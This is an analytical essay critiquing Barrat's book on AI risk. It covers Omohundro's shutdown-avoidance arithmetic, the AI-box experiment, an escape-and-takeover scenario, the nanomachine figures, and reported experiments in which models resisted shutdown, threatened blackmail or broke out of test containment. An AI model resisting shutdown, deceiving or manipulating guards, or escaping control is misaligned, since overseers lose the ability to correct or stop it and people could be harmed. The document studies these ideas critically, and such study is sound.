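To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chess machine's utility is the number of games it wins over the next year. It expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off. It estimates the chance of being switched off at 50%. If it does nothing to prevent this, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500.

Now suppose it can also copy itself to another computer. Copying takes up the time of 50 games but cuts the chance of a successful shutdown to 10%. The expected utility of copying is 0.9 × 950 + 0.1 × 0, or 855. The machine copies itself, although no one programmed it to value survival and it has no fear of death.

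Omohundro (2013) takes this reasoning further in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He writes that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, the robot will look for a way to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. He published this about seven months before Barrat's book.

Designers might prevent the problem by subtracting points whenever the machine interferes with its off switch. By the same sums, a penalty of 400 reduces the value of copying to 455, so the machine leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 355 would work. Omohundro warned, however, that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. For instance, a penalty for copying would not stop the machine from persuading its owner to leave it on.

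The result reverses if the utility function counts games won by any machine and the owner plans to replace this one with a better model that would win 1,200. Doing nothing is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,200, or 1,100, while copying is worth 0.9 × 950 + 0.1 × 1,200, or 975. The machine has no reason to resist replacement, because its goal does not depend on its own survival.

All these examples assume that the machine knows about its off switch and can do something about it. An ordinary chess program only searches through board positions. It has no representation of its owner or its power supply, so it never makes this calculation. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University blog, took Omohundro to be talking about existing kinds of AI. His abstract limits the claim to "sufficiently advanced" systems, but his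 chess robot example made him easy to misunderstand.

### How Barrat retold it

Barrat introduces the argument in chapter 1 to explain why his fictional superintelligence, the Busy Child, escapes. He returns to it in chapters 5 and 6, "Programs That Write Programs" and "Four Basic Drives". The title of chapter 6 matches the four drives listed in Omohundro's 2007 paper and Summit talk.

Barrat summarizes the argument briefly in chapter 1. He writes that the machine will want energy or anything it can exchange for energy, that it will want to improve itself, and that "most of all, it will not want to be turned off or destroyed". He gives Omohundro's reason: a machine that is off can't fulfil its goals. As a summary for people who have never heard of expected utility, this is clear and mostly fair.

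The most obvious change is that this passage omits Omohundro's condition that the drives appear *unless* someone counteracts them. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because Omohundro often wrote just as confidently. In his 2008 paper, he says that a chess robot "will resist being turned off" and will try to break into other machines, after the brief qualification "without special precautions". Barrat keeps a similar condition for the book as a whole, calling extinction likely only if people do not prepare very carefully. But a reader of the passage about drives could easily conclude that they come with intelligence itself and that no designer could remove them.

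Barrat also gives self-awareness a new role, writing that "once it is self-aware" an AI will go to great lengths to fulfil its goals. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that pursues goals, so in his argument a machine doesn't have to become self-aware first. He used "self-aware" in a more ordinary sense. The Kurzweil Library's *Steve Omohundro* (2007) summarises a podcast in which he gave the example of Microsoft Windows, which can't detect that it has crashed or determine why. A self-aware system in his sense would find the fault in its code and fix it.

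Later in the chapter Barrat comes close to this meaning when he says that a machine able to improve itself is aware of its skills and weaknesses. But by then he has also written that the machine "wants its freedom", and most general readers will be picturing a conscious prisoner. The publicity text printed with the extract encourages this with the phrase "survival drives much like our own". People usually fear death without calculating how it would affect their other projects, whereas Omohundro's chess machine protects itself only when that helps it win more chess games, so changing its goal could remove the behaviour.

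Barrat could fairly attribute the argument to "AI theorists" and "scientists" in the plural, because Yudkowsky held similar views and Bostrom had published his own version in 2012. But they read and cited one another. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) complained that the whole family of AI disaster stories rested on a few questionable concepts that "only cite each other for support". *AI prediction case study 5*, written by researchers sympathetic to the concern, classified Omohundro's claim as resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement, while Barrat's wording makes it sound more like a scientific finding.

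Chapter 1 also leaves out the hopeful part of the argument. Omohundro thought the best of these tendencies could bring "a new era of peace and prosperity", and in 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines human-friendly goals was extremely hard. He does not seem to have minded appearing in the book, since his biography on Edge, a website for scientists and writers, mentions it.

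### Marcus and the philosophical objections

Gary Marcus questioned this argument in his October 2013 *New Yorker* article on Barrat's book. Barrat had argued that any sufficiently complex goal-driven system would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources. Marcus objected that the AI systems of the day showed no such tendencies, but he conceded that machines' goals might change as they became more intelligent, and he thought Barrat was right to raise the question. He was similarly cautious in a PBS interview, saying there was some reason to think the stories about dangerous machines were fanciful but no proof that they were.

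Omohundro could accept everything Marcus observed. The systems of 2013 could not reason about their own shutdown, so their failure to resist it did not test his argument. But the same limitation meant that those systems could not support the argument either, so in 2013 it rested entirely on reasoning about machines that did not exist.

Loosemore attacked that reasoning, arguing that Omohundro and the Singularity Institute's writers assumed a particular kind of AI, with goals stated as explicit sentences and a utility function that ranks states of the world. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of this kind. He proposed an alternative in which many weak constraints act at once, so that no single badly written goal can control the system. He said the world's roughly seven billion humans were working examples of this design.

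Omohundro would presumably reply that self-improvement eventually turns any design into a utility maximiser. Human self-improvement gives some reason to doubt this. Omohundro joked in Memphis that it was an $8 billion industry, and its customers have not become the rational agents of economics textbooks. But people can't rewrite their own brains, while a machine might be able to rewrite its program, so the comparison is inconclusive. Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, also listed the messiness of human motivation among four possible weaknesses in the theory.

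Philosophers now usually discuss the argument as "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps in it. First, a machine may have many goals, and staying switched on may help with one, such as playing chess, while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict the machine's choice, we would have to know all its goals and how much weight each has.

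The second gap concerns catastrophe, because Barrat's conclusion requires machines that resist shutdown even when their actions are about to destroy humanity. Destroying humanity would ruin many goals, including any that depend on human welfare. An advocate must therefore show that the machine gives no weight to those goals, or that something else outweighs them. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but argues that the usual premises don't establish it. Omohundro does assume this about his chess robot, whose utility function contains only chess. Whether real machines will resemble it depends on how people build and train them.

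### What the proofs assume

Omohundro wanted a rigorous science of goal-driven systems, and other researchers have since tried to develop one. The simplest idea behind their proofs is to count outcomes. Suppose switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps four others possible. If every ranking of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the machine's goal, "off" comes first in one case in five. In the other 80% of cases, the machine does better by staying on. If a running machine has 99 outcomes available, the figure rises to 99%.

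Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2021. They showed that in many environments most goals make it best to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Their proof assumes that the world is finite and that the machine understands it completely and always chooses optimally. The proof also counts possible goals much as the example does, but engineers do not pick goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may not describe the goals that training produces. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the requirement of optimal choice in 2022, and Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the result to trained agents in 2023.

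The philosopher Elliott Thornley took a different approach in 2024, which Thorstad sets out in detail. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. He proves that the agent will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better that way. An agent that expects to do better after shutdown will try to cause it, as the chess machine with a superior replacement might.

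The theorem needs six assumptions. Five of them concern consistent choice:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It favours a higher chance of a better result.
- It does not care how probability is divided between results it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.

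The sixth assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button and has no objection to the interference itself. This assumption is the easiest to dispute, because a designer might deliberately build an agent that violates it, for example by adding a penalty like the 400-point one in the chess example.

Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. He explains this by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers under a certain condition. A machine could similarly prefer to continue its work in general but prefer to stop when asked. The theorem does not rule out such a machine, though it does show that ordinary goal-seeking won't produce one by itself.

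### Experiments on language models

In 2025 researchers began to report that large language models were behaving in ways that looked like Omohundro's prediction. These models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can carry out tasks on a computer. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude 4 that year, it described a test in which the model had access to fictional e-mails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

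The scenario was artificial, and the researchers had given the model the means of blackmail, so the result is little evidence of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. It does show that a model could connect its own shutdown with a way of preventing it, which the systems Marcus was describing in 2013 could not do.

In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a larger study, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told each model that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

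The researchers then tried to stop this with clearer instructions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers explained that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

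Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed what the results meant. The original instructions asked models to complete a task and gave no sign that shutdown would do more than interrupt it, so the models may have been confused about which instruction took priority. In their 2025 tests of three leading models, Rajamanoharan and Nanda strengthened the shutdown request and added that the model should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

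That last result is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct, since a system that valued its own existence should have resisted more strongly. It is more consistent with the example of the chess machine, which has no reason to resist when a better player will take over its work. The models may also just be following instructions when they understand them.

Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. Nothing harmful was at stake in the mathematics task, a single study of a single task can't support broad conclusions, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. The last point is fair for the runs with clear instructions to comply, but not for the first set of runs, in which three models resisted about nine times in ten.

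Some of the dispute matters less to Omohundro's argument than it might seem. He claimed that machines would avoid shutdown because it stops them finishing their work, not because they would love life. A model that disables a shutdown script to complete its mathematics problems is doing roughly that. Better instructions removed the behaviour, which is also consistent with his definition of a drive as something that designers can counteract. That result is much less consistent with the impression in Barrat's first chapter that such drives come automatically with intelligence.

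The experiments also leave the more ambitious parts of Omohundro's theory untested. He expected machines to acquire these drives by rewriting themselves into ever more rational agents, but the models in these tests did not rewrite themselves. They learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off, and from further training that rewarded them for completing tasks. Either kind of training could produce resistance to shutdown without any move towards a single utility function. Marcus's observation that existing systems showed no such tendencies is now out of date, but the evidence so far supports Omohundro's prediction better than his explanation.

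## The intelligence explosion and the escape scenario

Omohundro's drives give a machine a reason to escape from its makers. Barrat needed other people's ideas to explain how it could become powerful enough to succeed, why its guards could not hold it, and how it could then kill everyone. He combined these ideas in the story of the Busy Child, which opens *Our Final Invention*.

Barrat's Busy Child is an AI on a supercomputer that runs at about twice the speed of a human brain. It rewrites its own program every few minutes, and each rewrite makes it 3% more intelligent. Its makers let it gather huge amounts of data from the internet, then disconnected it because they expect an intelligence explosion. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. It considers every way of persuading, threatening or tricking its guards. Once free, it hides copies of itself on other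 computers, seizes power and water supplies, and gets people to build self-copying machines the size of molecules. These machines take apart the living world for material, including 6.9 billion people.

In Barrat's escape scenario, the runaway rise in intelligence comes from I. J. Good. Its speed comes from Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the hard takeoff theory, in which an intelligence explosion takes only hours or days. The contest between the captive AI and its guards follows Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, and the makers' belated worry about "friendliness" uses his word. The molecular machines go back to K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s. Barrat credits Good in the chapter but mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler, so a reader can't tell that three of the scenario's five parts come from Yudkowsky.

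### Good's argument and his change of mind

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Barrat traces the idea to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned simple visual patterns. Good thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

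His argument is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities can design a better machine than its human makers could, and that machine can design a better one again. Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof". It gives good reason to think that human ability would no longer set the limit, but it doesn't establish how fast or how far the machines would improve, because each new design might be harder to find than the one before. Good offered one reason to expect a large jump. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money.

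Barrat quotes Good's paper more carefully than most popular writers, who usually stop where Good calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, a phrase that Barrat's title echoes. Barrat includes the condition that follows, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat also travelled to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught, and interviewed Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. He also interviewed the statistician Golde Holtzman, who used to have dinner with Good every Saturday. Until then Barrat had counted Good among the optimists, with Kurzweil. Pendleton remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but she could not at first recall when.

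On Barrat's last day in town, Pendleton gave him a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998, the year he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat believed that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. Writing in the third person, Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

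This is the best original reporting in the published extracts from the book. After Good's death, Barrat visited people outside the Singularity Institute's circle and asked about Good's opinions, and their answers corrected his own view of Good. He slightly overstates the finding in his first chapter, where he writes that Good "concluded" that superintelligence was our greatest threat, although Good wrote only that he suspected it.

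Good's worry was also older than Barrat's account suggests. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) stressed both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. Yudkowsky co-founded such an association thirty years later. Good seems to have known from the start what could go wrong, and by 1998 he thought it much more likely. His reason, rivalry between nations, does not depend on Omohundro's theory of drives.

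### The arithmetic of the Busy Child

If every rewrite adds 3%, the machine's intelligence after *n* rewrites is 1.03ⁿ times its starting level. To find when it reaches a thousandfold gain, set 1.03ⁿ = 1,000. Then

n = ln 1,000 / ln 1.03 ≈ 234

Two days contain 2,880 minutes, so the machine needs to finish a rewrite about every 12 minutes. This is consistent with Barrat's statement that each one takes "just minutes".

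They depend, however, on constant returns. The last rewrite has to bring the same 3% as the first, and in the same 12 minutes, although the machine will presumably have made the easiest improvements early on. Small changes to this assumption produce very different stories:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Every rewrite adds 3% and takes 12.3 minutes | A thousandfold gain in two days |
| Each gain is 1% smaller than the last (3%, 2.97%, 2.94% and so on) | About fifteenfold after two days, and never more than about twentyfold |
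| Each gain is 1% larger than the last | A thousandfold gain in about 25 hours |
| Every rewrite adds 3%, but each takes 1% longer than the last | A thousandfold gain in nearly eight days |
| Every rewrite adds 3%, and the machine works faster in proportion to its intelligence | A thousandfold gain in about seven hours |
| Every rewrite adds 3% but takes a month | A thousandfold gain in nearly twenty years |

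The case in which gains shrink by 1% each time is the most damaging to Barrat's story, because the machine improves with every rewrite but its total improvement never exceeds a fixed limit. At the opposite extreme, if the machine works faster as it becomes more intelligent, the rewriting times shrink so quickly that any number of rewrites would fit into about seven hours. No real computer could do that, so something physical would have to stop the process. Good's argument gives no reason to believe one row over another.

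It is also unclear what increases by 3%. The Busy Child measures itself with IQ tests, but an IQ score only shows how someone ranks against other people. The average is 100 by definition, and a person who scores 140 is not 40% more intelligent than average in any sense that could be multiplied up to a thousand. Speed can be multiplied, and Barrat sometimes seems to mean speed, as when he writes that the machine solves problems "billions, even trillions of times faster than a human".

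But his supercomputer runs at only twice the speed of a brain, and its makers have cut it off from all other computers, so every further gain has to come from better software. Better software can bring very large gains on some problems and none on others. For example, any program looking for a name in an unsorted list may have to check every entry.

### Objections to a takeoff in hours

Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on his Bayesian Investor Blog in 2014, thought its weakest claim was that a machine could become superintelligent within hours. He pointed out that many people who had worked on general AI, such as Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Goertzel also expected a slower rise.

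Barrat writes that the first self-improving AI to escape "is already the winner". That is plausible if the AI can go from human level to a thousand times human level over a weekend, before a rival company or a government notices. If the same rise takes ten years, other machines will be nearly as capable at every stage, and people will see some failures while they can still correct them. McCluskey asked why Barrat paid so little attention to this slower case. He also asked whether someone who saw only a 1% chance of the first general AI conquering the world should still worry, which is a fair question for Barrat's critics as well.

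Robin Hanson had made a related objection in his debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which firms sell to and copy from one another, so a single project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

Another difficulty is that research involves more than thinking. Suppose thinking takes up 80% of the time in a research project, while building equipment and waiting for experiments take the other 20%. Even a machine that thought infinitely fast would make the project only five times as fast. To speed it up further, the machine would also have to shorten the experiments or do without them.

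In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky answered by comparing an AI to a nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, but it grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. A machine's ability to improve itself might cross a similar threshold without much warning. Yudkowsky could also answer the point about experiments by saying that a better mind needs fewer of them because it learns more from each.

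In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated the whole dispute as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Some of his evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and natural selection kept favouring larger ones even though they needed more food and made births more dangerous. He took this as a sign that returns do not fall steeply around the human level.

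This is a reasonable argument against anyone who thinks intelligence must stall near the human level, but it is much weaker support for a takeoff in two days, since evolution took millions of years to make the change. Yudkowsky called the subject "an open problem" in the title of his paper's last section. The Busy Child story, published the same year, uses a fixed 3% without indicating that its main source considered the size of the returns unsettled.

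### What the AI-box experiment tested

The Busy Child's makers have one protection left, a rule against connecting its computer to a network. People had often suggested to Yudkowsky that a sealed machine would be harmless because a guard could always refuse to let it out, so he invited them to test this themselves.

Under the rules Yudkowsky published in 2002, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They type in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, but the AI can promise anything within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can announce that it has supplied one, and both players treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping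 out of character. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result.

Yudkowsky wanted to test the claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Since no transhuman AI existed, he played the part himself. He reasoned that if an ordinary person could persuade a gatekeeper to let the AI out in one evening, a far more intelligent machine surely could.

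Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Russell stood to gain $10 and McFadzean $20 by refusing to let him out, but both let him out. In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, against people who offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

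If the players reported the results honestly, even one win in these games is enough to refute the claim that no human being could ever talk a determined gatekeeper round. But the games are almost useless for estimating how often an AI would succeed. With three wins in five games, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to about 95%. The same man also played the AI every time and chose his opponents. He won both games with tiny stakes but only one of the three with large ones, so gatekeepers may hold out better when they have more to lose, and a person guarding a real superintelligence would have a great deal to lose.

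The secrecy makes the wins even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private so that nobody could read them and say "I wouldn't have fallen for that". But this prevents anyone from checking whether his arguments would work outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper might let the AI out because he thinks a win would usefully warn the public about AI, a motive a real guard would not have. There is no evidence that this happened, and Yudkowsky says he won "the hard way", without bribes or a clever trick. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the same online discussions, suggested questioning gatekeepers in public beforehand, so that outsiders could judge how firmly they had made up their minds. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports one more win for the AI. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

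Barrat reported the score accurately in the extract in Greater Kashmir and summed it up by saying that the AI "usually got out of the box". He did not mention there that both defeats came at the end, after the stakes had risen.

The game also differs from Barrat's story in giving one gatekeeper sole power over the decision, whereas a group guards the Busy Child. Yudkowsky's rules exclude trickery. Barrat's machine might hide its code in a gift of software, or pretend to break down so that its makers connect it to another computer to find the fault. Neither trick would count as a win in Yudkowsky's game, so his results can't show whether either would work. The tricks depend on ordinary computer security, and a machine would not need to be a thousand times more intelligent than its guards to exploit a connection made carelessly.

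### Friendly AI as the alternative

The experiment supported Yudkowsky's larger case for Friendly AI. If no guard or wall can hold a superintelligence, safety depends on its goals, and its designers must settle those before it becomes powerful. Barrat dramatises this well. The Busy Child's makers wonder whether they can still add friendliness to the program, and he replies that the machine would probably not let them unless it was certain the change would help it reach the goals it already had.

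Barrat uses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to show why a list of rules would not be enough. In Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot walks in circles because its orders conflict with the law requiring it to protect itself. The laws also use words such as "injure" and "human being", which no one has defined precisely enough for a machine. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed a more flexible approach, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, but he had no method for programming it. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and would act where those wishes agreed.

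In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he called building a Friendly AI "impossible", meaning that nobody could yet see how to do it, though no proof ruled it out. He advised readers to be very suspicious of anyone offering an easy solution, such as keeping the AI in a box.

McCluskey raised the objection, common among newcomers, that software clever enough to take over the world might also be clever enough to work out what its makers meant. Yudkowsky's side could answer that understanding a wish is different from having it as a goal, just as a salesman can understand that a customer wants to save money without sharing that goal. McCluskey thought either outcome was possible. He wanted people who expected the machine to follow its makers' intentions to explain how it would interpret its goal before it reached human level, while its understanding was still poor. In his Bayesian Investor Blog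 review, he complained that people on both sides, including Barrat, jumped to the conclusion that suited their attitude to the risk.

### The nanomachines

After its escape, the Busy Child teaches people to build what Barrat calls nano assemblers. Drexler described such machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage. Drexler imagines a machine with robot arms about a hundred atoms long, which fix molecules in place one by one according to instructions on a tape. He allows a billion atoms for the whole machine and assumes it can place a million a second, so it takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to copy itself.

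At 1,000 seconds per doubling, ten hours is enough time for 36 doublings. A single machine would become 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, which is Drexler's "over 68 billion". Barrat gives the same total for the same ten hours but says each copy takes a minute and a half. At that speed, the machines would reach 68 billion in 54 minutes, and ten hours would allow 400 doublings. The total would then have 121 digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

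Barrat's other figure, that the copies would outweigh the Earth near the end of two days, has the same problem. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so its descendants would need about 138 doublings to match the Earth's mass. That takes about 38 hours at Drexler's speed but only three and a half at Barrat's. Barrat evidently used totals based on 1,000 seconds per copy but gave a different copying time.

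The minute and a half has two likely explanations. It may be a slip of the decimal point, since Drexler describes 1,000 seconds as "a bit over fifteen minutes". Or it may come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas 2000), which estimated a minimum copying time of about 100 seconds for a simpler machine. Barrat almost certainly drew on that paper, directly or through someone else, because he uses its unusual word "ecophagy" (eating the environment) and its point that the machines would give off enormous waste heat.

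Freitas had instead wanted to find out what would limit such machines, and he concluded that heat would be one of the main limits. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume all life on Earth. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner and respond. He also thought that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, and that they could get hardly any usable energy from ordinary rock. By his figures, they could turn at most about 23% of the mass of living things into copies of themselves, or roughly a five-billionth of the mass of the Earth.

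In Barrat's version, the heat burns up the biosphere, and he doesn't mention that it might also slow the machines' replication and make it detectable. He says the machines would stop copying themselves before they outweighed the Earth because the superintelligence would have other work for them. Drexler had given a simpler reason, that the chemicals would run out first. Barrat also mentions turning desert sand into food, but an assembler could not do this with sand alone, because it rearranges atoms without changing one element into another. Sand is mostly silicon and oxygen, and food also needs carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen.

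None of these errors changes the basic argument, since a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone might find another way. But they suggest how Barrat came by the passage. The people around him had been reading and arguing about this material for years. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers into a vague debate but had several concerns about the paper. McCluskey argued in his own comments on it that the machines could cut up living matter first and leave most of the heat-producing work for later, which would weaken Freitas's reassurance. Vassar's early interest in the dangers of nanotechnology also outlasted his move to AI. A document on the Lifeboat Foundation's website cites a 2006 proposal he wrote with Freitas for a defence against such machines.

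This shows that the most frightening page of Barrat's first chapter relied on an older set of worries within the same circle. It doesn't prove that Vassar or anyone else gave him the figures, because Drexler's book and Freitas's paper were both easy to find. Outside that circle, Drexler's assemblers were controversial. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley had argued publicly since 2001 that they could not work. Barrat calls the assembler "hypothetical" once and then describes in detail what it would do to human bodies.

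### Self-improvement and containment since the book

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to build a research "intern" first, then a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028.

This may be the beginning of the feedback Good described, though it doesn't look much like the Busy Child. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, with no short program they can rewrite every 12 minutes. Making a better one usually takes weeks or months of training on a great many chips. An AI that did all the research itself would still have to wait for that training to finish.

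Barrat's warning about containment has held up better. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside organisations, Anthropic in a disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 and OpenAI in an incident report of August 2026. Anthropic's cases involved tests that people had set up incorrectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI incident and reported that same August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

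While working on a task, the model went beyond the limits of the test through a technical weakness. This is closer to the tricks in Barrat's story than to Yudkowsky's game, since the model did not have to persuade a gatekeeper. Barrat assumed that the intelligence explosion would come before the escape. This far smaller lapse in containment happened without an explosion, with a model nowhere near a thousand times more intelligent than its makers, and the testers could study it afterwards.

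## Ben Goertzel and disagreement among the builders of general AI

Of the people Barrat dealt with, Ben Goertzel did the work most like that of the unnamed engineers who build the Busy Child. He was openly trying to create a general intelligence. He had also held a post at the Singularity Institute, but he thought its central warning was wrong.

### A builder at the institute

In 2008 Goertzel's company, Novamente, released some of its code to start OpenCog, a project to build AGI with software that anyone may read, use and change. Goertzel did not expect a single technique to be enough, so OpenCog combines several AI methods, including his own system for reasoning with logic and probabilities. Its programmers give it explicit goals, though Goertzel expected a learning system to redefine these over time.

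In a 2010 essay that also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel recalls that the Singularity Institute and Novamente together provided OpenCog's first funding. He became the Singularity Institute's Director of Research, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship faded after Vassar took over as leader. Once the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

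An organisation that warned about AGI had therefore funded an attempt to build it. Goertzel knew the institute's arguments, liked its staff and shared many of its assumptions. He also had a project to defend, which some of the institute's supporters wanted to fail.

### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010, Ben Goertzel wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and commenters replied that creating an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. Goertzel answered that October with the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defined the Scary Idea as the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

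Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity and disputed only how likely this was. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear statement of the argument, so he put one together from four premises. He thought the conclusion followed if the premises were true.

One premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, but he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, challenged a similar intuition when the two debated by e-mail. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel calls reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse a "STUPID goal". Muehlhauser replies that it is stupid only relative to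 Goertzel's own goals. Both defined intelligence as skill in achieving goals of any kind, so neither definition rules out a highly intelligent machine with a goal like this.

Muehlhauser was right about the definitions, but they don't establish which goals real machines will probably have. Goertzel argued this in a later review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015). He wrote that people will design and teach the first AGIs, so these won't be a random sample of possible minds.

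Another premise is that human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for actual human values. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. Yudkowsky was instead concerned that a short instruction such as "make us happy" has its usual meaning only for someone who shares our background, and that a machine might carry it out by putting electrodes in people's brains. Goertzel replied that this was an argument against machines that maximise a fixed formula. He thought a machine that lived among people might absorb their values without such a formula, though he admitted that it could also learn the wrong lessons.

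The remaining premises concern a hard takeoff. Goertzel thought one was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about how often a takeoff would end badly if the machine seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. He thought this would depend on features of AGI that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early versions.

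Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof the institute wanted. The proof would rest on current physics, which physicists may revise, and on a mathematical definition of "safety", which nobody had. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought came closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

Goertzel proposed to build limited systems first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and to study how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue, stop, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect humanity from dangerous technologies. This plan works only if early systems reveal their faults. Bostrom later argued that they might not, because a machine with bad goals could behave well until it was strong enough to take over, which he called the treacherous turn. Baum,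 Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, contrasted this with Goertzel's expectation that a machine less clever than its makers would give itself away, because sustained deception is hard and the machine would probably misbehave before it had learned what to hide. They named this scenario the "sordid stumble".

In recent tests, language models resisted shutdown or threatened blackmail. These tests are roughly the kind of experiment Goertzel had in mind, and researchers caught the models misbehaving, as he predicted. But a model that successfully deceived its testers would look well-behaved, so such results can't rule out Bostrom's case.

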